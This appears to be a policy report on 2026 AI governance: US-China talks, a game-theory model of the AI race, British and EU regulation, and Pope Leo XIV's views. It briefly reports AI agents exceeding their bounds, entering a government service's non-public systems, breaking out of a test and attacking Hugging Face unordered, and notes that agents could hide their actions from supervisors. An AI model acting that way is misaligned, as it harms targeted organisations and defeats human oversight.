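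China's Commerce Ministry later gave a fuller account, reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The trade teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. They set up an AI dialogue under Bessent and He, as part of the existing trade consultations, and held its first session. The dialogue therefore has two senior leaders who already know each other, but it puts economic officials in charge of a security problem, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks.

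On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Zee News' *US and China must ensure AI develops under 'human control'* (2026) prints the post beside Xi's remarks at the White House. Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's stance contrasted even with Xi's. The two leaders did differ in tone, but the official summary of the talks does not record Xi asking for a treaty, a pause or a new law, so Trump's claim about China was more plausible than it sounded.

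The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel on 25 and 26 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical. The main differences are in what officials said around the statements. The table also draws on Bessent's speech in New York on 10 November, which *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers, and on the Chinese reaction to Trump's new name for AI, which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports.

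| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence" Dialogue; both sides agreed to use the term | AI Dialogue; China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Timing | Next exchange by November | First session already held in September; next one by the end of November |
| Subjects | Risks and benefits; testing models before release; keeping human judgement in command | Risks and benefits; preventing misuse and abuse; human control |
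| Incidents | A direct channel for swift alerts about serious incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

Exchanging testing methods would be the most useful item for preventing loss of control. But it comes from Bessent, who was describing what he expected, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list it.

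### Shenzhen and the dispute over chips

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips to stop Chinese companies from renting computers abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that overseas data centres would supply almost a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

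The summit was friendly nonetheless. Xi met Trump at the airport with a hug, and the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump said of AI that "we have to watch it", but he still opposed regulation.

Bessent afterwards told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. So far this rests on his account, as VOA found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Xi and President Biden had made a much narrower agreement in November 2024, that people, not AI, should control decisions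 to use nuclear weapons.

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert. They do not seem to have announced a separate November session of the dialogue either, so the presidents' meeting may have taken its place. In September the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The memorandum would also help the two countries communicate during an incident.

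China objected to the new chip rules and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for several minerals that American manufacturers need. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was "having some patience".

### The race as a strategic problem

Trump argues that the United States must race because China will. A simple game shows when that reasoning works. Suppose each country either races or holds back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one races, it takes the lead and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2, because both pay for the race and neither gains a lasting lead.

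Each country that races also adds an expected loss, *L*, from AI that escapes control. Both countries bear this loss, because such a system would not be confined to one of them. The American score comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | −*L*, 4 − *L* |
| **United States races** | 4 − *L*, −*L* | 2 − 2*L*, 2 − 2*L* |

The points are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with the size of the danger:

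- If *L* is less than 1, racing pays whatever the other country does. Both race, although both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.
- If *L* is between 1 and 2, each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint is stable once they reach it, but so is a race.
- If *L* is more than 2, a country should hold back even if its rival races, because its own racing would add more danger than advantage.

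Trump's policy makes sense if *L* is below 1. *L* can be below 1 even if AI is very dangerous, because it measures only the danger that one more racer adds. But someone who thinks two reckless projects are much more dangerous than one should reach a different conclusion from the same facts about China.

Verification matters most in the middle case. In that case, a country should hold back if it puts the chance that its rival is also holding back at 2 − *L* or more. It needs to be 75% sure if *L* is 1.25, but only 25% sure if *L* is 1.75. Inspections can provide that confidence, while a friendly summit provides much less.

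Inspections can also help when *L* is below 1, provided the agreement is meant to last. If *L* is 0.5 and the scores are monthly, a country that cheats gets 3.5 points a month instead of 3 until its rival notices and starts racing too, after which it gets only 1. If inspectors took six months to catch it, it would gain three points and then lose them in six weeks. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off unless a six-month lead is enough to win the race for good. Fast self-improvement would make an agreement much harder to keep because it could make such a lead decisive.

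Notification achieves less than verification, because a government that receives an alert learns that something has gone wrong but not whether its rival is holding back. An alert can still help limit the damage. That lowers *L* and makes racing slightly more attractive, though the world may still be safer. Alerts could also make racing less attractive, because a sceptical president might conclude from a series of frightening reports that *L* is larger than he thought.

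The game leaves out America's lead over China. If both countries stopped today, America would keep that lead, so Beijing might see a joint halt as permanent second place. Washington might fear that China would use the halt to catch up in secret.

### Shared danger or only accidents?

On a hopeful reading, the talks show that a government can reject global rules and still work with its main rival on a shared danger. Bessent has talked with Chinese officials about AI agents that escape control, which could cause a crisis neither government wanted. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

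This is a realistic worry. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the American government was behind the intrusion, and a prompt call could have prevented a dangerous mistake.

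Most of the details support the sceptical reading that the channel deals only with accidents and misuse, while the race goes on as before. The two governments have not agreed to limit the capability of any model or the speed of development, and Washington tightened its chip controls in the same week as the summit. In his November speech, Bessent himself warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

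A channel that covers only accidents could still matter, because a loss of control would probably begin as one. How much it would help depends on what counts as an incident. If governments had to report only AI that gets into the other country's computers, China would not have to tell the United States about an agent that escaped from one Chinese company and attacked another until the agent had also reached American computers.

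A duty to report failures inside laboratories would give both governments more time, but each would reveal its own companies' weaknesses to its rival. Chan suggests starting with technical information that is not sensitive. Trump and Xi will have another chance to settle the definition in December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida.

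## Governments and parties in Britain and the European Union

At the Florida summit, Trump is due to hand the presidency of the G20 to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who hopes to use it to agree the kind of international rules that Trump has rejected. Burnham has an ally in Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Both want people to keep control of frontier models, and both are trying to get more AI built and used at home. These aims are compatible if the AI they want to build is different from the AI they fear, which is easier to believe of a program that reads X-rays than of a data centre designed to train the largest models.

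### Burnham's "line in the sand"

Burnham leads the centre-left Labour Party and took office in July 2026. He has admitted he took some persuading before giving AI its own cabinet minister, according to a Politico article retold in Greek in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He wants every nation to accept the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to 10 Downing Street's account, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

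Burnham's main evidence was a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute is "highly uncertain", but believes AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute's assessment is useful because it sees some models before their release and has no product to sell, though its funding depends on politicians taking the danger seriously. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about eight times that of its American counterpart.

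Burnham also cited a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before. He said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not identified them. The attack is evidence that people misuse AI, a different problem from AI that improves itself beyond anyone's control. Stronger cyber defences would help a great deal against misuse but only a little against uncontrolled self-improvement.

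He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", named after the city where its leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027. It would have four parts:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
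4. AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Governments could write rules on reporting and independent checks fairly soon, since the leading companies have already promised to let outside evaluators in. Rules on control would be much harder to write. If the institute's letter is right, nobody can yet show that people will be able to control much more capable systems. A government that took the "line in the sand" literally would have to stop companies from building such systems until somebody could show this, which Burnham has not proposed. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting, and these may show more precisely where he would draw the line.

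The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives the Compact one clear advantage over the Call for Control, a statement Burnham did not sign. But the G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block the text or weaken it until it contains no new commitments, and G20 declarations are not binding in any case. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. One senior figure familiar with the British discussions told Politico that Britain would have to build something like a "coalition of the willing". Without the United States and China, such a coalition would look much like the group that Finland and Norway have already assembled.

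Burnham accepts that the world cannot wait for the Manchester summit, which is a year away. At the rates the UN's scientific panel gave in July, AI agents will by then be able to handle software tasks three to eight times as large as they can now.

### International principles before a British bill

Burnham wants international agreement before he introduces a British law on AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Labour's election manifesto had promised binding regulation of AI, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) reports. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate within a year to make companies keep their voluntary promise to submit frontier models for testing. Ministers then delayed the bill, and unnamed Labour sources told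 The Guardian that the government was trying to please the Trump administration. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, also quotes the Labour chair of a parliamentary committee who suspected the same motive.

By July 2026, a minister had answered a House of Lords question about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth" bill (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In late September, the government restated in a written answer its policy that existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

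The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from several parties and both houses of Parliament, had rejected that approach two weeks earlier. Its report of 14 September asked for an AI bill and a single independent regulator with the power to punish companies. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee points out that British regulators cannot test a model before its release or block one that is too dangerous. The AI Security Institute has no statutory power either, so developers work with it voluntarily.

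Most of the report concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions computers make about them. The committee also suggested prohibiting the development of superintelligence, at least in some circumstances, and would leave the details to a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, took a more favourable view of current law, telling the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable" under it.

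Britain has good reasons to negotiate first. The leading developers are American, so a British law could keep a model off the British market but could not stop a company from training it in California. Britain also depends on American goodwill for access to advanced models. In July the chair of a Commons committee noted that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some of them, according to a parliamentary transcript. Darren Jones, a former Labour minister who wants Burnham to sign the Call for Control, thinks the institute's special access partly explains why the government stays close to Washington. He proposes that Britain sign anyway and offer to broker an agreement with the Americans on how to apply the call, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

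These are stronger arguments against a sweeping law than against a short one. Parliament could require developers to give the institute access to any frontier model they sell in Britain, which would make an existing practice compulsory. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Burnham's officials have already threatened companies with legislation if they are not transparent. The threat would be more credible if the government had a bill ready. A draft would also give other G20 countries a specific proposal to discuss, whereas few people seem to know what form the Compact would take.

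### The British parties

The Liberal Democrats, a centrist opposition party, have gone further than Burnham. In September their leader, Ed Davey, proposed a new safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also proposed a global treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI, which the Call for Control did not. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords, had already signed an international appeal for "red lines" that AI must not cross. In a January debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), he pointed to a spying campaign, detected by Anthropic in September 2025, that used AI agents. Davey's treaty would be as hard to verify as any other, and his party would not have to negotiate it while in opposition.

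Under Rishi Sunak, the Conservatives, the main centre-right party, hosted the Bletchley summit and founded the institute that Burnham now relies on. But in 2023 they also decided not to create an AI regulator or a dedicated AI law, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Labour described much the same policy in its written answer of September 2026 to Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who had asked what Britain was doing with other governments to minimise the dangers of superintelligence. His question shows that the worry exists on the right too, though one peer does not speak for his party.

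The clearest attempt to reconcile regulating AI with building its infrastructure comes from within Labour. The LabourList article supports investment in AI infrastructure across Britain, on the grounds that the country needs AI as a tool, but wants regulation of superintelligence, which the leading companies are openly trying to build. This position is coherent, but it requires someone to decide when a tool has become too capable, and the same computers can run both AI tools and superintelligence.

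Labour has meanwhile encouraged data centre construction. It classified data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024 and later created "AI growth zones", where developers get faster planning decisions and help with power. Burnham's government is now adding duties to protect data centres from hackers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but these do not limit construction. Davey's pause would not by itself stop data centre construction either. This does not show where Reform UK, the right-wing populist party, or the Greens stand on either issue.

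### Von der Leyen's call to slow down and Europe's gigafactories

Von der Leyen went further than Burnham on the pace of AI development. In her annual State of the Union speech on 16 September, she told the European Parliament that the heads of the most advanced AI companies had said it was "time to slow down on the self-recursive models". She argued that governments had no reason to be vaguer about the danger than the companies were. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she also warned of hacking on a new scale. She presented the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, as a reason for Europe to lead international work on the problem. Five days after the speech, she signed the Call for Control.

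Her practical proposals were milder. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main laboratories about how Europe could support the industry's own efforts to "pace the frontier", and work with partners on testing, verification and early warning. The Commission would therefore help companies that chose to slow down, but it did not propose requiring them to do so.

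Much of the AI part of the speech was about using the technology, with new initiatives promised in health, transport, farming and food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) notes a change from 2025, when the Commission had treated European AI as essential to the continent's independence. Von der Leyen now said that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. If she means that, Europe would give up little by slowing the frontier, since the companies that would have to slow down are mostly American. That makes the call easier for her to make than it would be for Washington, although it does not make her wrong.

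Her plans for computing power fit less well with that view. In the same speech she said that Europe needed its own AI capabilities, particularly for national security, and that the EU must increase its computing power. Help Net Security notes that she gave no figure for the increase. She said the EU had already done work on "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres. When she announced them in February 2025, she said they were for training very large models. If they are used that way, Europe will be joining a race that she wants others to slow down. They could also run hospital software, or give European researchers enough computing power to study safety without asking an American company. It would help if the Commission required any developer that trains a frontier model in a publicly funded centre to accept independent evaluation, a condition it could impose without a treaty.

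### The delay to the AI Act

Three months before von der Leyen praised the AI Act in her speech, the EU had postponed part of it. The Act puts its heaviest general duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that help to select job applicants, mark exams, identify people by their faces or run power grids. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moved the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026). The package also banned "nudifier" programs, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

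The practical case for delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems was strong. Companies were supposed to comply with technical standards that did not exist yet, and the Commission had missed its own February deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, as Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications* notes. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), which argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that they only gave Brussels more time. Supporters of the Act object instead that job applicants must wait 16 more months for protection because officials were late.

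The delay reveals little about Europe's attitude to extinction risk, because the postponed rules cover systems such as programs that rank job applicants. These can treat people unfairly but will not escape human control. Since August 2025, separate rules in the Act have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of control under the official code of practice. The Omnibus did not postpone those duties. They are legally binding, whereas Britain's institute needs developers' permission to test their models.

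### How the European Parliament voted

The Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and ministers from the member states adopted the law on 29 June. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* breaks down the result by political group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 167 | 0 | 1 |
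| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

These votes were on the whole package, so they are an imperfect guide to what each group thought of the delay. The Greens and the Left both complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, yet three quarters of the Greens who voted supported the package. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that both groups welcomed the ban on nudifiers.

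The right abstained for the opposite reason. The Conservatives and Reformists thought the package did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development, and the two far-right groups also wanted more simplification. All three still supported delay but disliked the compromise that came with it. In March, when the Parliament voted on its opening position for the negotiations, 569 members voted in favour and 23 abstained, according to the Greek site InfoCom. In June these three groups alone accounted for 135 abstentions.

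One amendment from the Conservatives and Reformists would have specified that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*. The Act already exempts much of this work, but the amendment would have mattered more for loss of control than the delay does. The Parliament never voted on it, and three weeks later OpenAI's agents broke out of a test.

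Nationality also influenced the vote. Of the 73 French members who took part, 57 abstained and only seven voted in favour, while 66 of 90 Germans supported the package. Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* notes that most French liberals and Socialists broke with their groups by abstaining. The French government, like Germany's, had backed the wider plan to simplify digital rules.

### Party lines in Europe and the United States

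European parties divide over AI regulation roughly as American ones do. Groups further to the right in the European Parliament are more likely to want lighter rules for AI companies, and the Left was the only group to vote mainly against the package. But the centre-right and centre-left usually decide the outcome together. In the votes that EU Matrix counted, the European People's Party sided with the Socialists against the Patriots 57% of the time, and with the Patriots against the Socialists only 15% of the time. A centre-right politician in Brussels therefore has less reason than a Republican in Washington to see AI rules as the opposing side's policy.

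The resemblance is weaker on existential risk. Von der Leyen, from the centre-right, repeats Dario Amodei's slogan about pacing the frontier. Burnham, from the centre-left, quoted a warning from a British institute that the Conservatives created. None of these leaders dismisses the risk as a "hoax", as Trump does. Some American Republicans also disagree with him, as Steve Bannon's campaign for compulsory testing showed, but a Republican who takes the danger seriously has to contradict the president.

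Europe's leaders agree, but they have not yet faced a hard choice. Those on both sides can support human control as long as it means only meetings, voluntary testing and principles for other countries' companies. A vote on whether to slow the training of frontier models in Europe's own gigafactories would be a better test, because the European People's Party would have to choose between von der Leyen's warning and its wish for a more competitive Europe.

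## Pope Leo XIV and other religious leaders

Pope Leo XIV, the first American pope, contradicted Trump six days after the president's UN speech, telling reporters that experts' concerns about AI were not "fake news". Unlike von der Leyen and Burnham, he has no AI industry to build up, so he gives up little by calling for restraint. But he cannot pass laws for anyone outside Vatican City, so he has to rely on persuasion. He had made his main case four months earlier in an encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching.

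### The encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*

Within days of his election in May 2025, Leo told the cardinals that AI was a new industrial revolution. The Independent's *Pope Leo XIV speaks out against AI* notes that he took the comparison from his namesake Leo XIII, who wrote a famous letter in 1891 about industry and the lives of workers. Leo XIV published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. Vatican departments had already issued a document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, but an encyclical carries much more authority, as a commentary on *Magnifica Humanitas* from an ecumenical website explains.

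Leo bases his view of responsibility on the claim, in paragraph 99, that machines feel neither joy nor pain, do not mature through relationships and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Valledaostaglocal's *Mai delegare all'intelligenza artificiale la decisione di togliere una vita umana* (2026) quotes the passage. If he is right, a machine cannot answer for what it does, so the people who build, sell and use it must. Some philosophers think that a future AI might have feelings, but Leo's conclusion could still hold, since owners are responsible for their dogs' bites even though dogs feel pain.

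Leo wants governments to regulate AI so that it respects human dignity, and companies to keep it serving humanity. According to The New Indian Express' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, the encyclical also calls for a slowdown. Leo therefore asked for one before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and four months before Dario Amodei's essay.

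These moral claims do not depend on any forecast. Even if AI had no chance of causing extinction, companies would still have to answer for the harm they cause, and governments would still have to protect people from it. In a passage quoted in a Bulgarian report on the Vatican's work, Leo writes that on many concrete questions the Church does not claim to have the final word and encourages honest debate among experts. A Catholic can accept Leo's position and still think, as Yann LeCun does, that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

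Some of Leo's most alarming phrases are about war. When he presented the encyclical on 25 May, he said talks with industry leaders had convinced him that AI "needs to be disarmed". Some of them had warned him of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance, according to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026). The phrase quoted in the headline of Winfield and Santalucia's article that month, *Pope Leo warns of ‘spiral of annihilation’* (2026), also referred to AI in warfare. Both phrases are closer to António Guterres's worry about "killer robots" than to the fear that AI will escape its makers' control.

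Leo raised that fear more directly at the end of August. TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV* reports that he asked, without answering, whether people would be able to control these machines in future or might become victims of their own inventions. In the same remarks he complained that AI is concentrated in the hands of large companies that states struggle to control.

### The press conference of 28 September

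On the flight back from a four-day trip to France, a reporter asked Leo what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent catastrophic risks from AI. He replied that people needed to "sit down and talk about" the problem. He said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. But he thought people should take experts' concerns seriously, and he did not believe anyone had invented them for financial or other gain.

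The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026) quotes Pope Leo calling for dialogue and research so that AI never becomes able to "destroy humanity". Angelus News' *Pope Leo urges action on AI dangers but not in 'panic mode'* adds that he was "relatively optimistic" about this because enough people were seriously interested. Aleteia's *Flying to France, Pope Leo addresses US issues* (2026) reports that, on the flight to France three days earlier, he had said a Vatican commission was in contact with many leaders in AI, many of whom were open to preventing such an outcome.

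Leo accepts that AI might destroy humanity but gives no odds, which puts him closer to the UN's scientific panel than to Anthropic's Evan Hubinger. His argument requires only that the experts are sincere and might be right. Their sincerity is well supported, since Jacob Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to speak out. It is also hard to deny that they might be right when experts disagree. But the argument does not settle how much to give up for safety. Two people who put the risk at one in a million and at 10% can both take it seriously and still disagree about a slowdown.

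Leo was sharper about Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. He had read that day that Huang had announced a way to put guardrails into some AI models, and he remarked that Huang was "the same one" who wanted no limits and no government regulation. Angelus News printed the remark as "There is no one, however, that says there should be no limits", which reverses its meaning. The Associated Press account carried by The New Indian Express supports the first version, which appeared in The Straits Times.

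### Personhood, oversight and institutions: the address of 30 October

A month later Leo received about 20 people from a conference that the Pontifical Academy for Life had organised with the Future of Life Institute. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute. Russell warned at the conference that leading developers admit the superhuman machines they want to build could well kill everyone on Earth.

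Leo's own speech was calmer. He called a certain unease legitimate and said that people recognised the right direction but were "not yet doing enough" to move forward, as Aleteia's *Armes autonomes, droit des robots* (2026) reports in French. He offered five considerations:

1. The future of AI depends on human choices, so people can guide its uses, change them and, when necessary, reject them.
2. Machines are tools, not persons.
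3. People must oversee decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force.
4. AI should serve the common good, and its benefits should reach those who need them most.
5. The world needs international institutions that can put ethical principles into practice.

According to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), Leo opposes legal personhood for AI because it could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". A company could blame its agent for a break-in, and the agent might have no money to pay for the damage. In discussing the Hugging Face incident, Nguyen and colleagues similarly warned that talk of "rogue" agents could let OpenAI's managers avoid responsibility.

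However, companies are legal persons too, which is why a victim can sue one. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a special legal status for the most advanced robots, so that the robots could be responsible for compensating for damage they cause. With compulsory insurance, this status might get victims paid faster. It would still be a poor substitute for holding the developer liable, because a developer that can shift liability to its product has less reason to make it safe.

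The word "tool" can also be misleading, because OpenAI's agents organised an attack that nobody had ordered. Leo is right that this does not make them persons, but a safety rule that treated them as ordinary tools would not address the danger that they can act without orders.

Leo said supervision of AI has to be "effective, informed, and responsible", so an official who approves a computer's recommendations without understanding them would not meet his standard. His examples were adding someone to a list of military targets or to a border-control database, according to Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială*. In both cases people have handed a decision to a machine and could take it back. Loss of control is a harder problem, because even a conscientious supervisor can fail to oversee an AI agent that hides what it is doing.

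Leo came closest to that problem when he said that a reliable system is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences people cannot adequately foresee or control. Taken literally, this would count against building superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it. But he was ranking two kinds of system, and he did not ask for a ban on the more powerful kind. He did ask for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, ahead of talks in Geneva in November.

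NDTV (2026) reports that Leo considers many of the necessary ethical principles already known. He thinks they lack enforcement through common standards, independent oversight, and a way to challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. He did not say who should run the institutions responsible for enforcement or how they would inspect an unwilling country.

### Where Leo and Trump contradict each other

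Leo did not name Trump at the press conference, and the two men are not always talking about the same thing.

| Subject | Trump | Leo | Is there a contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the warnings are genuine | "Hoax", "phony threats" | Not "fake news" | Yes |
| International rules | "Totally rejects" any international scheme to control AI | Wants effective international institutions with independent oversight | Yes |
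| The race | "Whoever wins AI, wins" | Treating AI as a race means forgetting the people left behind | Partly, since Leo is talking about inequality and Trump about China |
| Size of the danger | "Not nearly as real as they talk" (November) | Gives no estimate | Not necessarily |
| AI in war | Agreed with Xi to keep humans involved, according to Scott Bessent | Wants human oversight and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Not on human involvement |

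The most important gap in Leo's argument is that he doesn't explain what the United States should do if China refuses to cooperate. His objection to an AI race would carry more weight with Trump's supporters if he did.

They agree about many of the benefits. On 24 September Leo told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that AI could advance medicine and strengthen food and energy systems, according to RIIAL's *El Papa*. In the same speech he spoke of AI's heavy use of energy and water and called for urgent action on climate change. Trump's remark that the "very same people" warn about AI and global warming therefore fits the Pope, though Leo relies on AI specialists for his concerns about AI.

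### How the Church reaches lawmakers

Leo has many ways to reach politicians. In June 2025 he spoke about AI to the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, and parliamentary delegations from 68 countries, as The Star's *Pope Leo urges politicians to respond to challenges posed by AI* (2025) reports. In July 2026 the Vatican sent a message to a UN summit on AI in Geneva. The next month Leo addressed an international network of Catholic legislators, whose annual meeting was about AI. AgenSIR's *il mondo non ha bisogno di un’intelligenza artificiale che diminuisca l’umanità* quotes his call for "political authority guided by conscience". The Holy See is also a party to the convention under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, so it can argue for a ban in those talks. But the convention works by consensus, so a single military power can block a ban.

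Since May, a Vatican commission under Cardinal Michael Czerny has coordinated the Church's work on AI. RIIAL's *IA, llamamiento a favor de las normas y la responsabilidad humana* reports that Czerny told the October conference he wanted to move from words and ideas to possible policies and concrete actions, and asked, "Who should do what?" The choice of advisers will influence the answer. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous research, and an Anthropic co-founder, Christopher Olah, spoke at the launch of the encyclical. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), Leo thanked Olah and accepted his invitation to "walk together". Both organisations have expertise, but the commission would learn more if it also heard from researchers who think the danger is small.

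In the United States, Catholic bishops recently set up a task force to discuss AI, human dignity and children's safety online with technology leaders and lawmakers. More than a dozen bishops met members of Congress on 16 September, according to The Dialog, a Catholic newspaper in Delaware. They asked for safeguards such as the Kids Online Safety Act. The House of Representatives had passed a version without the Senate bill's "duty of care", which would require online platforms to take reasonable steps to protect children from certain harms. The Senate then adjourned until after the midterm elections without resolving the difference.

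The bishops' request to Congress is narrower than Leo's moral argument. Leo speaks of AI that could destroy humanity, while the bill his bishops support is about what websites and apps do to children. Supporting it is a sensible lobbying choice because the bill already exists and has support in both parties, but it would do nothing to stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test.

The Pope has also had a potential ally in Vice President Vance, a Catholic convert. Vance said in May 2025 that the Church was better equipped than the American government to give moral leadership on AI, but the administration has not followed the Church's lead on international rules.

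### Evangelicals, other faiths and the religious case for speed

Evangelical Protestants took up the subject before Leo did. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement of principles on AI with dozens of evangelical signatories. The signatories rejected the idea that people can hand their moral accountability to a machine, as Leo later did in his own writing. They expected AI to far surpass many human abilities, but said they did not fear the future because nothing that people create can defeat God's plan.

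That belief gives a Christian a reason for calm that does not depend on the technology. It does not show that AI is safe, since believers who trust in God's plan still take precautions such as wearing seat belts. But it may make predictions of human extinction sound theologically wrong to some evangelicals, who might listen more readily to a warning about children or human dignity.

Other evangelicals have warned about loss of control. In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two pastors friendly to Trump, wrote to him about AI. They wanted America to lead in AI and supported rapidly developing tools that cure diseases, but they opposed building autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. They also pointed him to the new pope's interest in AI.

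The Vatican launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM and others in 2020. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed it in January 2023, and Buddhist, Hindu and other leaders followed in Hiroshima in July 2024. They committed to principles such as transparency, inclusion, accountability and privacy. Agreement came easily partly because these principles apply to ordinary AI systems and do not require signatories to take a position on whether AI could cause human extinction. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of what Muslims or Buddhists think about superintelligence.

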